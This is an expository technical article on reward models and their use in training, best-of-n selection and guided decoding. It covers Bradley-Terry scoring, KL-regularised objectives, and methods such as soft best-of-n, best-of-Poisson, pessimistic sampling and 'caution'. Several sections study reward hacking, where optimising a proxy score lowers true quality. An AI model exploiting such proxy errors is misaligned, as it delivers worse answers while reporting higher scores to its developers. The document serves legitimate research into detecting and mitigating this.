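# Training on a reward model versus using it to filter or steer at inference

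## What a reward model is and where its scores can be used

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number estimating how good the answer is. Developers of large language models build reward models because it is hard to write rules for what makes an answer good, but people can fairly easily judge which of two answers is better. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind ChatGPT. In RLHF, a language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can also be used at inference, without changing the language model's weights. A developer can sample several answers and show the user the highest-scoring one, or withhold an answer whose score is too low.

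The choice between these uses matters because every reward model's scores are estimates with some errors, and different errors affect training, selecting and blocking.

Reward models are one kind of learned scorer. Others include safety classifiers, which estimate how likely a text is to be harmful, and probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input instead of its text. The language model whose answers are scored is called the policy. The reference policy is that same model before any scorer has influenced it.

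### From comparisons to a score

The training data for a reward model consists of comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. One person asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. The training record contains only the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, so nobody can tell from it whether the annotator liked the correct name, the caution or the extra length.

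To turn such records into numbers, most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose every answer has a hidden strength, and the chance that answer A beats answer B is A's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

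The last expression is the sigmoid of the gap between the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance that people prefer A is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual winner, averaged over the dataset. In the example, the loss for the pair is −ln 0.731, about 0.31, if the annotator preferred A, and −ln 0.269, about 1.31, if the annotator preferred B. The size of the gradient with respect to the score gap is one minus the winner's predicted probability, which is 0.27 if A won and 0.73 if B won. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this larger gradient for surprising verdicts as implicit hard-example mining.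 It also says that the gradient is largest for pairs with similar scores, which is slightly off, since the gradient is larger still for pairs that the network ranks the wrong way round.

There is less agreement on how long to train a reward model. Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the most common practice is a single pass over the data, to avoid overfitting. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained their own reward models in *RewardBench 2* and found that further passes can help.

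The formula uses only the differences between scores. As Lambert notes, adding 5 to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Since annotators compare answers to the same prompt, one could even add a different constant for each prompt without changing the loss. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and an answer that scores 1.2 on a cooking question isn't necessarily better than one that scores 0.8 on a question about tax law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". Such scores are still enough for picking among several answers to one prompt. The definition in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) requires only that, for a fixed prompt, a higher score should mean a better answer. A fixed cut-off for all prompts needs scores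 that are comparable across prompts, which is one reason why people who build a scorer for blocking tend to use labels such as "harmful" and "harmless" instead of comparisons.

### The score as a linear readout of activations

To build the network, developers take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that produces next-token probabilities, and attach a layer with a single output. Inside the model, each token of text has a vector of activations, its hidden state, which one layer after another updates. The new layer reads the final hidden state at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole prompt and the whole answer. With h for that vector,

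r = w · h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a constant. In the survey by Liu and colleagues the length of h is 4,096 for Mistral 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B, so the part of a 7-billion-parameter reward model that does the scoring proper amounts to about four thousand numbers. The network computes outputs at all the earlier tokens too, but the standard recipe discards them both in training and in use, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out. Each score takes one forward pass, with no text to generate.

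A linear probe has exactly this form. Liu and colleagues observe that if one holds the underlying network fixed, fitting w to comparisons is logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' hidden vectors (b cancels out). Logistic regression on hidden vectors is also a standard way to fit a probe. Reward-model training usually adjusts the whole network, so h itself shifts towards whatever predicts the preferences, whereas training a probe leaves the network unchanged. A probe also typically learns from yes-or-no labels and often reads the policy's own activations.

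Probes and reward models are similar enough that a probe can sometimes replace a reward model. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWIFT, a scorer that is linear in the policy's hidden states. SWIFT computes a reward and a weight at every token, and the answer's score is the weighted average of the rewards. For the policy Llama 3.1 8B, it has about 270,000 parameters. This policy alone solved 47.2% of the competition problems in the MATH benchmark. Taking the highest-scoring of 64 attempts raised that to 62.6% with SWIFT, and to 53.4% with the best of six open reward models of roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters. SWIFT had an advantage because it was trained on the same policy's solutions to the same kind of problem. But when Guo and colleagues fine-tuned one of the large reward models on such solutions,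 it reached only 50.2%. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, the fine-tuned model roughly matched SWIFT, with 91.0% against 90.6%.

It is also useful to distinguish a scorer's output from its internal representations, because the vector h contains much information that the number r loses. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores that a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B gave to two answers about what mitochondria do. A one-sentence answer saying that they generate energy through cellular respiration scored 1.23. A longer answer, which described protein synthesis (chiefly the work of ribosomes), scored −0.92. The gap of 2.15 corresponds to a predicted 90% probability that the first answer is preferred. The two scores don't show whether the second answer lost points for being wrong or for being wordy.

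To test what information the vector h contains, Huo and colleagues froze a range of reward models and fitted new linear classifiers to h, one for each of six qualities, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. On a two-way harmlessness test, the classifier reached 90.9% accuracy with GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B. With RM-Gemma-2B it reached 54.5%, below the 68.7% for Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary language model used as a baseline. Both reward models had learned from preferences, but only the first offers much basis for judging harm.

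A reward model's hidden vectors can also separate answers that its scores confuse. Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, found that a reward model sometimes gave nearly equal scores, or scores in the wrong order, to answers with clearly different meanings, even though their hidden vectors were far apart. To use this information in reinforcement learning, they sampled eight answers for each prompt and moved each answer's score towards the scores of answers with similar hidden vectors. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended questions, the resulting policies scored up to 8.27 points higher than policies trained on the raw scores. The gain seems to come from information in the vectors, because smoothing all the scores towards the group average had little effect, and assigning the vectors to the wrong answers did worse than no smoothing.

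### Where the scores go

The same scorer can be used both in training and at inference. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3 12B to predict whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, would judge that Gemma had properly retracted or corrected a false claim. Running the probes cost about one-ninetieth as much per rewarded correction as running Gemini. The researchers used the probes' scores first as the reward in training, and then at test time to pick the best of 32 attempted corrections.

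The uses differ in what they change and what they demand of the scorer.

| Use | What changes | Once the scorer is gone | Cost per answer | What the scorer must judge correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among finished answers | Which of n sampled answers the user sees | The effect ends | n generations and n scorer passes | The reference policy's answers to one prompt, above all those with the highest scores |
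| Guiding generation | Token probabilities or activations while the model writes | The effect ends | From almost nothing, for a fixed change to activations, up to a scorer pass for every candidate token | Unfinished answers |
| Blocking | Whether the user sees this answer | The effect ends | One generation and one scorer pass; less for a probe on activations that the policy computes anyway | Answers near the threshold, for all prompts, including prompts from people trying to get past it |
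| Training | The weights, and with them every later answer | The effect stays | Nothing extra in use, after a large outlay during training | Answers from each successive version of the policy, including kinds that no annotator ever saw |

The third column shows both an advantage and a drawback of training. A policy that has trained on the scores no longer needs the scorer, so it costs the same to run and answers as quickly as before. But it also keeps whatever the scorer got wrong until someone retrains it, whereas a developer who finds a fault in a filter can replace the filter the same day. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) notes that methods that act at inference also remain available when the weights are frozen or inaccessible.

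Selection is the use whose compute requirements grow most visibly. Each additional sample requires another full generation but raises the expected top score by less than the one before. Guidance can take more or less compute, depending on the method. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general form of a common rule, which adds a multiple of the score of the text so far to the log-probability of each candidate token. This requires scoring partial answers, but an ordinary reward model is trained only on complete ones.

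The rows can overlap. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a probe with a threshold, which is designed for blocking, to supply a signal during training.

### The objective that selection and training share

The proxy reward is the number a scorer gives, and the true reward is the quality that number stands in for. Liu and colleagues write the true reward as the proxy plus an error term that varies from answer to answer. This error may be small on average over the comparisons in the training data, but it can still be large on the answers with the highest proxy reward, which are the ones any search for high scores will find.

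For this reason the usual objective sets a price on moving away from the reference policy. For a given prompt, find the distribution over answers π that maximises

(expected proxy reward under π) − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy's distribution and τ is the price. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)], summed over all answers y

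The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under π to its probability under the reference policy, averaged using the probabilities under π. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and infinite if π gives any probability to an answer that the reference policy could never produce.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, each with probability 50% under the reference policy. Moving to 73.1% for A and 26.9% for B gives a divergence of 0.731 × ln(0.731/0.5) + 0.269 × ln(0.269/0.5), which is 0.278 − 0.167 = 0.111 nats. Always answering A gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Let A score 1 and B score 0, with τ = 1. The expected score minus τ times the divergence is then 0.5 for the reference policy, 1 − 0.693 = 0.307 for always answering A, and 0.731 − 0.111 = 0.620 for the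 intermediate distribution, which is the maximum over all distributions.

That optimum has a general formula, for which *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model's answers during decoding, gives a short derivation. Treat each answer's probability as a variable, subject to the condition that they all sum to one. At the optimum, shifting a sliver of probability from one answer to another cannot bring any gain, so the quantity r(y) − τ ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)] must be the same for every answer that has some probability. (In the example it is 1 − 0.380 for A and 0 + 0.620 for B, hence 0.620 both times.) Solving for π gives

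π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective is strictly concave, so there is only one such solution. In words, the best policy is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by the exponential of its score, and then rescaled. A constant added to all the scores for one prompt disappears into Z, so the arbitrary zero point of a reward model does no damage here. Papers differ in notation, and many write β for 1/τ.

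The lower τ is, the more the score counts. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) describe the two extremes in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*. With no weight on the score, the solution is the reference policy itself, and as the weight grows without limit, the solution becomes the highest-scoring answer that the reference policy can produce. Between these extremes, the starting probabilities matter a great deal. If the reference policy had given A only 1%, the same scores with τ = 1 would raise it to just 2.7%, and reaching even odds would take a τ of about 0.22. The probability that the reference policy gives to good answers is called coverage. Methods that sample from a frozen model depend on it directly, which *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) calls a fundamental limitation.

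Nobody can compute π* exactly for a real language model, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF and best-of-n selection (sampling n answers and returning the top scorer) as two ways of approximating it. RLHF stores the approximation in the weights, while best-of-n leaves the weights unchanged and reshapes the distribution by choosing among samples. Wang and colleagues caution that plain best-of-n may not come close to π* when n is finite. A softened version picks among the n samples at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/τ), and its divergence from π* shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

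Although the two uses share a target, they are not interchangeable, because the reward model scores different answers in each. Selection draws all its candidates from the reference policy, and its particular weakness is that the highest of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. Training changes the policy, which then produces new kinds of answers, and if this goes on long enough the true reward can fall while the reward model's score keeps rising. Liu and colleagues stress that good predictions on the answers in the preference data do not guarantee good predictions on the answers an optimised policy produces. This affects the choice of reward model. Malik and colleagues found that for RLHF a reward model should come from the same model lineage as the policy, and that choosing the top scorer on a benchmark can give a markedly worse result. A reward model's accuracy is therefore hard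 to interpret without knowing how its scores will be used.

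## Picking the best of several answers

The simplest way to use a reward model at inference is best-of-n selection, in which the developer draws n answers independently from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. The n generations can run in parallel, and the only setting is n. A larger n makes the samples more likely to include a good answer, but also more likely to include a bad one that the reward model overrates.

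### How far selection moves the policy

The KL divergence between the distribution of the returned answers and that of the reference policy depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive the divergence from the reference policy by ranking all the answers that policy could give by their scores and letting u be an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1. A single random answer is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of n answers lands below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its percentile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over best-of-n answers, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

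The formula gives 0.64 nats at n = 4, 1.84 at n = 16 and 5.91 at n = 1,000. Each doubling of n doubles the compute and adds at most 0.69 nats. The formula does not depend on the quality of the reward model, so it gives the same divergence for a good one and a useless one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is an upper bound. The true divergence is smaller when the samples often repeat the same answer, and zero when the policy always gives the same one.

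Best-of-n also cannot raise any single answer's probability by more than a factor of n. It can only return an answer that the policy has sampled, and the chance that an answer appears among n samples is at most n times its chance of appearing in one. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses this fact in its proofs. If the reference policy writes a certain harmful answer once in a million attempts, best-of-100 returns it at most once in 10,000, however highly the reward model scores it. The same limit applies to a brilliant answer that is equally rare.

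The limit gives much less protection against errors that are merely uncommon. If 1% of the policy's answers to a prompt are bad and the reward model scores them above all the others, best-of-n returns a bad answer whenever the samples include one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 3.9% at n = 4, 15% at n = 16 and 63% at n = 100.

To see how this affects average quality, we assume that the reward model ranks the other 99% of answers perfectly and that each answer's score is its percentile. We also assume that a good answer's true quality equals its score and a bad answer's true quality is 0.

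| n | KL divergence (nats) | Average score of the returned answer | Chance that it is bad | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 3.9% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 9.6% | 0.81 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.94 | 15% | 0.79 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.99 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.00 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 |

A reward model that is right about 99% of answers thus makes best-of-100 worse than taking the first answer. The developer would not see this from the scores, because the average score rises with each row of the table.

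### The winner's curse and the hacking threshold

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe best-of-n as subject to what economists call the winner's curse. The answer with the highest score is likely to be one that the reward model has overrated, just as the highest of many bids for the same item tends to come from someone who has overestimated its value.

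Selection can improve answers even when the reward model overestimates the quality of the selected ones. Suppose that true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. The best-scoring of 16 answers then has an average score of 2.50 and an average true quality of 1.25. For the best-scoring of 100, the averages are 3.55 and 1.77. True quality rises even though the overestimate (score minus true quality) grows from 1.25 to 1.77.

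Khalaf and colleagues use the term reward hacking only when true quality falls. They consider any selection method with a setting, such as n, that raises both the expected proxy reward and the KL divergence as it increases. Hacking occurs if, past some value of the setting, the expected true reward drops below its level at that value while the other two quantities keep rising. This value is the hacking threshold. In the table above, the threshold is n = 10, where average true quality peaks (tied with n = 9).

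The paper's main theorem states that, as selection gets stronger, the expected true reward changes direction at most once. It can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. With a single turning point, a developer could increase n until quality stopped improving and be sure that no larger n would do better.

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem too broadly, for any bounded, non-negative true reward. For example, suppose an answer is correct only if its score is in the top 0.01%, or in the top 10% but outside the top 1%. Best-of-n then returns a correct answer 9% of the time at n = 1, 70% at n = 20, 10% at n = 1,000 and nearly always at n = 100,000, so the curve has two turning points. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that works. The best-of-n curve can have no more turning points than a plot of average true reward against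 score percentile, so a single peak in that plot guarantees at most a single peak as n increases.

Gui and colleagues also show which kinds of error make quality decline. They assume that true reward is bounded and that the reward model's error is independent of it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, quality never falls as n grows, because very large errors are so rare that the highest scores still go mostly to good answers. With Laplace errors, whose tails are fatter, quality levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, such as a Student's t-distribution, an extreme score is almost as likely for a bad answer as for a good one, so quality eventually returns to that of a random sample. If instead the reward model makes its largest errors on bad answers, even normally distributed errors can push best-of-n below random choice.

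The evidence on how often real reward models behave this way is mixed. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a learned reward model and a task, with 32 answers per prompt, and found few failures at the top of the ranking, all in code generation. But they could not have seen faults that appear only at larger n. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) went up to n = 512 on GSM8K's school math problems, and accuracy rose and then fell with all three small reward models they tried.

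### Softer selection

One remedy is to rely less on the single highest score. Soft best-of-n, the softened rule from the previous section, picks one of the n answers at random with probability proportional to exp(λr), where λ = 1/τ. At λ = 0 it returns a random sample, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. Suppose one bad answer scores 1 and fifteen good ones score 0.5 each. Best-of-16 always returns the bad answer, while soft best-of-16 returns it 15% of the time with λ = 2 and 91% with λ = 10.

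Aminian and colleagues show that if scores run from 0 to 1, the KL divergence of soft best-of-n is at most ln[n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−λ))]. For n = 16 and λ = 1, this bound is 0.90 nats, about half the divergence of best-of-16. They find that softening helps most when the reward model is poor. With an accurate reward model, softening mainly discards good answers.

Soft best-of-n has two settings to tune. Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson, which has only one, μ. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1 so that there is always at least one sample, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. Averaging over the number of samples turns the power uⁿ⁻¹ into nearly an exponential in the score, which is the form of the ideal policy π* from the previous section. When scores are percentiles and both methods achieve the same average score, best-of-Poisson's divergence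 from the reference policy exceeds that of π* by at most 0.007 nats. A developer can therefore imitate RLHF at various strengths by changing μ, without training a new policy for each. Best-of-Poisson makes the search for a high proxy reward more efficient but does not correct the reward model, so true reward can still peak and collapse as μ grows.

All of these methods leave open how strong the selection should be. HedgeTune, also from Khalaf and colleagues, calculates this from a set of answers that have both a proxy score and a true score. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and then finds the setting at which a slight increase no longer changes the expected true reward. For best-of-n, this means solving

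∫ R(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, over u from 0 to 1

where R(u) is the true reward at percentile u. The algorithm solves the equation numerically and rounds n to a whole number. Its main drawback is the need for true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once, from a stronger model or from a reward model that is too expensive for everyday use.

The first test of the remedies used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a proxy reward whose ranking of the highest-scoring answers had been deliberately reversed. When the reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards. The second test used small reward models, with 44 million parameters, trained on the preferences of a larger one that served as the true reward. Where hacking occurred, a well-chosen λ reached the peak true reward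 without the later collapse. When a proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best choice was λ = 0, which means ignoring the proxy.

Softening works less well when a scorer has several kinds of error. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies softening to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. The method chooses among 75 candidate actions by predicted safety and task success. No single degree of softening was best for both safety and success under every type of error, and the paper reports a modest benefit.

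### What a scorer's errors can cost

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) studied how well any selection method can do with a reward model of a given accuracy. They measured accuracy by ε², the squared difference between proxy and true reward, averaged over the reference policy's answers to the prompt. An ε² of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. A developer may be able to keep this error small, because the policy can generate as many answers as needed for labeling.

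The other quantity in their analysis is coverage, which they turn into a coefficient by comparing the reference policy with a better target policy π*:

C = average of π*(y) / π_ref(y), over answers y drawn from π*

A larger C means worse coverage. If the target is the reference policy restricted to its correct answers, C is 1 divided by the share of the reference policy's answers that are correct, so C = 16 means it solves the problem once in 16 attempts on average.

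Huang and colleagues prove that for every selection method, and for every C from 16 up to the largest value possible, there are cases in which the method falls short of the target's expected true reward by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

For C = 16 and a squared error of 0.01, this is ¼ × √0.16 = 0.1, a tenth of the range if rewards run from 0 to 1. More sampling cannot remove the shortfall, because it comes from missing information. An average squared error of 0.01 allows an error of 0.4 on one-sixteenth of the answers, since 0.4² / 16 = 0.01, and the target policy may favour those answers. This is a worst case, and a scorer whose errors are spread evenly causes a smaller shortfall.

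Best-of-n can do worse than this limit because selection can multiply any answer's probability by n, and so can multiply the average squared error by n. The typical error on the returned answer can then reach √(n × ε²). With a squared error of 0.01, that is 0.2 at n = 4, 0.4 at n = 16 and the whole 0-to-1 range at n = 100. Huang and colleagues' guarantee for best-of-n adds this growing term to one that shrinks roughly as C/n, and they construct cases in which the loss does grow as √n. Choosing n is a compromise, because it controls both how widely the method searches and how much it relies on the scorer. Even with the best choice of n, the shortfall can be of order ε^(2/3), compared with an ideal of order ε. For a typical error of 0.001, and leaving constants aside, that is 0.01 against 0.001.

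Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, gives each of these its own setting. It aims at a fixed distribution in which an answer's probability is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

The developer chooses β, and λ is whatever cut-off makes the probabilities sum to one (it has nothing to do with the λ of soft best-of-n). This distribution maximises the expected score minus β times the chi-squared divergence, a measure of distance that penalises large increases in an answer's probability more heavily than KL divergence does. Weights therefore grow in proportion to the score above the cut-off, where π* has them grow exponentially. The algorithm has four steps:

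1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the weights max(0, (r − λ)/β) average 1 over those answers.
3. Go through the answers in turn, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight that any score could earn.
4. Return the first answer accepted or, if there is none, one further random draw.

In the earlier example with 1% bad answers, β = 0.02 puts the cut-off at a score of 0.8. An answer at the 90th percentile becomes five times as likely, and no answer becomes more than ten times as likely. The method returns a bad answer 9.75% of the time, whereas best-of-1,000 does so almost every time. Its average true quality is 0.84, slightly above the highest that best-of-n reaches for any n. The method's results are the same for a thousand samples as for a million, because further samples only bring it closer to its fixed target.

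Huang and colleagues tested pessimistic sampling on GSM8K and other benchmarks. With OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while that of pessimistic sampling kept rising. The next table shows how much each method improved on the accuracy of the policy, Phi-3-Mini, in per cent. Both methods used 8,192 samples, and pessimistic sampling used the best β.

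| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Only the gap for OASST is clearly larger than the margins of error. Pessimism prevented a loss with the weakest scorer and made little difference with the others. Changing the reward model mattered far more than changing the selection rule. Huang and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks understate the benefit of pessimism because every answer is either right or wrong. In that setting, their theory predicts that best-of-n is close to optimal if n is chosen well.

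### The case for plain best-of-n

Adam Block, who co-wrote that paper, has since co-written two others that dispute parts of it. In the first, Sriraman and Block object to using squared error to measure the reward model's accuracy, because multiplying every score by 10 greatly changes the squared error but doesn't change which answer best-of-n returns. They also point out that when people only compare answers, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists.

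Suppose a method is judged by its win rate, the chance that its answer beats a fresh one from the reference policy, with ties counting as half. Suppose also that the scorer's error is measured by how often it ranks two of the reference policy's answers differently from the true reward. Then best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, up to a logarithmic factor. This differs from the earlier result because the hard cases in the earlier proofs depend on rare answers with very high or very low rewards. Under win rate, each of those answers counts as one win or one loss, however extreme its reward.

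Best-of-n still does harm when n is too large. In the example with 1% bad answers, best-of-100 has a win rate of about 37%, worse than the 50% of a random sample. Sriraman and Block propose a simple fix: draw N answers and choose at random among the N/M with the highest scores. With M = 10 and 1,000 samples, the method picks at random from the top 100. However many samples the developer draws, no answer becomes much more than ten times as likely as in a single draw. In the example, this method gives bad answers 10% of the time and an average true quality of 0.85. It needs no rejection sampling and no estimate of a cut-off, but M needs tuning just as n does, so Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice wherever a decline at large n is not a concern.

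Which conclusion applies depends on how harmful a bad answer is. Win rate is a natural measure for a chat assistant whose users simply prefer some answers to others, but a poor one for rare, serious harm. In the example, at n = 4, the bad answers can lower the win rate by at most 3.9 percentage points, whether they are clumsy or dangerous.

The second paper, by Yu and colleagues, is about practice. They consider regularising the whole distribution too conservative because it penalises every departure from the reference policy equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong there. They note that Huang and colleagues' method rarely beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Their own method, called caution, lowers the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar.

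Caution, a method from Yu and colleagues, uses a second, smaller network trained on the policy's ordinary answers to predict one of the reward model's hidden layers. Its predictions tend to be less accurate on unusual answers than on typical ones. At inference, the method subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward model's score for each answer and returns the answer with the highest result. This reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching states where such predictions fail.

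They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, then tested it on GSM8K, the harder competition problems of MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult non-mathematical reasoning tasks. The policy was Llama 3.2 3B and the reward model was OASST. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
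|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and also raised the peak. On the two harder benchmarks, choosing the most familiar answer without the reward model worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score (last column). This is stronger evidence of OASST's weakness on those tasks than of how to correct a useful reward model.

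Part of the benefit may also come from formatting. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000. The solution also lacked the required marker before the final number, and caution moved it down to 996th place. In another, a short, correct solution in the required format rose from 976th place to first. But the method does depend on what the reward model has learned. When Yu and colleagues had the predictor imitate a random network instead of the reward model's hidden layer, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same test. A more accurate predictor did not help either. Larger predictors matched the hidden layer better even on unusual answers, which made those answers harder to distinguish from ordinary ones.

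In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue that the right amount of pessimism varies from prompt to prompt. When few answers score near the maximum, greedy selection is worthwhile because a conservative rule would rarely pick them. When many answers score near the maximum, small scoring errors can determine which one is selected, so a more conservative rule is safer. Their method estimates the shape of the upper tail from each prompt's scores and adjusts the selection rule accordingly. It outperformed fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and preference tests for a range of policies and reward models. The method needs no true scores, but the shape of the proxy scores alone cannot show whether the top-scoring answers are actually good.

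### Where the ranking has to be right

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of scores within one prompt, so a reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect which answer it picks. But the top of the ranking has to be accurate, and n determines how much of the top matters. Gui and colleagues calculate that at n = 64, half of the winners come from above roughly the 99th percentile. Errors confined to the top 0.1% of answers can change the average true reward by at most 1.6% of its range at n = 16, but by up to 63% at n = 1,000.

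A scorer can have such a fault even when its overall accuracy is high. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, true reward declined at large n although the scorer's rank accuracy was 0.828. They also produced a decline with a real reward model, Tulu, by changing only its input. Tulu scored 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem. When it was given both the question and the answer, the accuracy of the selected answers peaked at n = 64, with no significant drop afterwards. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower by n = 256.

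Because the candidates all come from the same fixed policy, a developer can sample and label some in advance to check the scorer on the kind of answer it will rank. Scoring errors on answers the policy never generates do no harm. However, the scorer can only pick a correct answer if the policy generates one. If the policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, best-of-16 will return a correct solution at most 1.6% of the time, even with a perfect scorer.

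## Guiding an answer while it is being written

Guidance applies the scorer while the policy is still generating an answer, whereas best-of-n selection applies it to finished answers. Guidance changes either the next-token probabilities or the activations from which the policy computes them.

Guidance can reach answers that selection would almost never find, because it can multiply an answer's probability by more than n, the limit when selecting among n samples. If scores run from 0 to 1 and have weight w, one step can multiply a token's probability by up to e^w, and these factors multiply across tokens. With w = 1, ten tokens allow a factor of up to about 22,000. Guidance can raise the probability of a bad answer just as much if the scorer overrates it.

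Guidance also requires more of the scorer than selection does. The scores must be valid for unfinished text. If the developer steers activations along the scorer's gradient, that gradient must still point towards better answers at activations that ordinary text never produces, and the change in activations must cause the desired behaviour, not just accompany it.

### Reweighting the next token

The usual rule gives each candidate token the total

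ln π_ref(token | text so far) + w × score(text so far, plus the token)

Exponentiating these totals and rescaling them to sum to one gives the new probabilities. Each is proportional to π_ref × exp(w × score), so w corresponds to 1/τ in the KL-regularised objective.

Suppose a user asks who the South African president is, and the policy has written "The president is". The table shows three candidates for the next token and the effect of two weights.

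| Next token | Reference probability | Score | Probability with w = 1 | Probability with w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob | 60% | 0.1 | 41.9% | 3.3% |
| Cyril | 30% | 0.9 | 46.6% | 90.0% |
| currently | 10% | 0.6 | 11.5% | 6.7% |

For w = 1, the three products are 0.6 × e^0.1 = 0.663, 0.3 × e^0.9 = 0.738 and 0.1 × e^0.6 = 0.182. Dividing each by their sum, 1.583, gives the fourth column. The policy then draws a token from the new distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. The probability of "Currently" rises slightly at the low weight but falls at the high one, because a large w concentrates probability on the top-scoring token.

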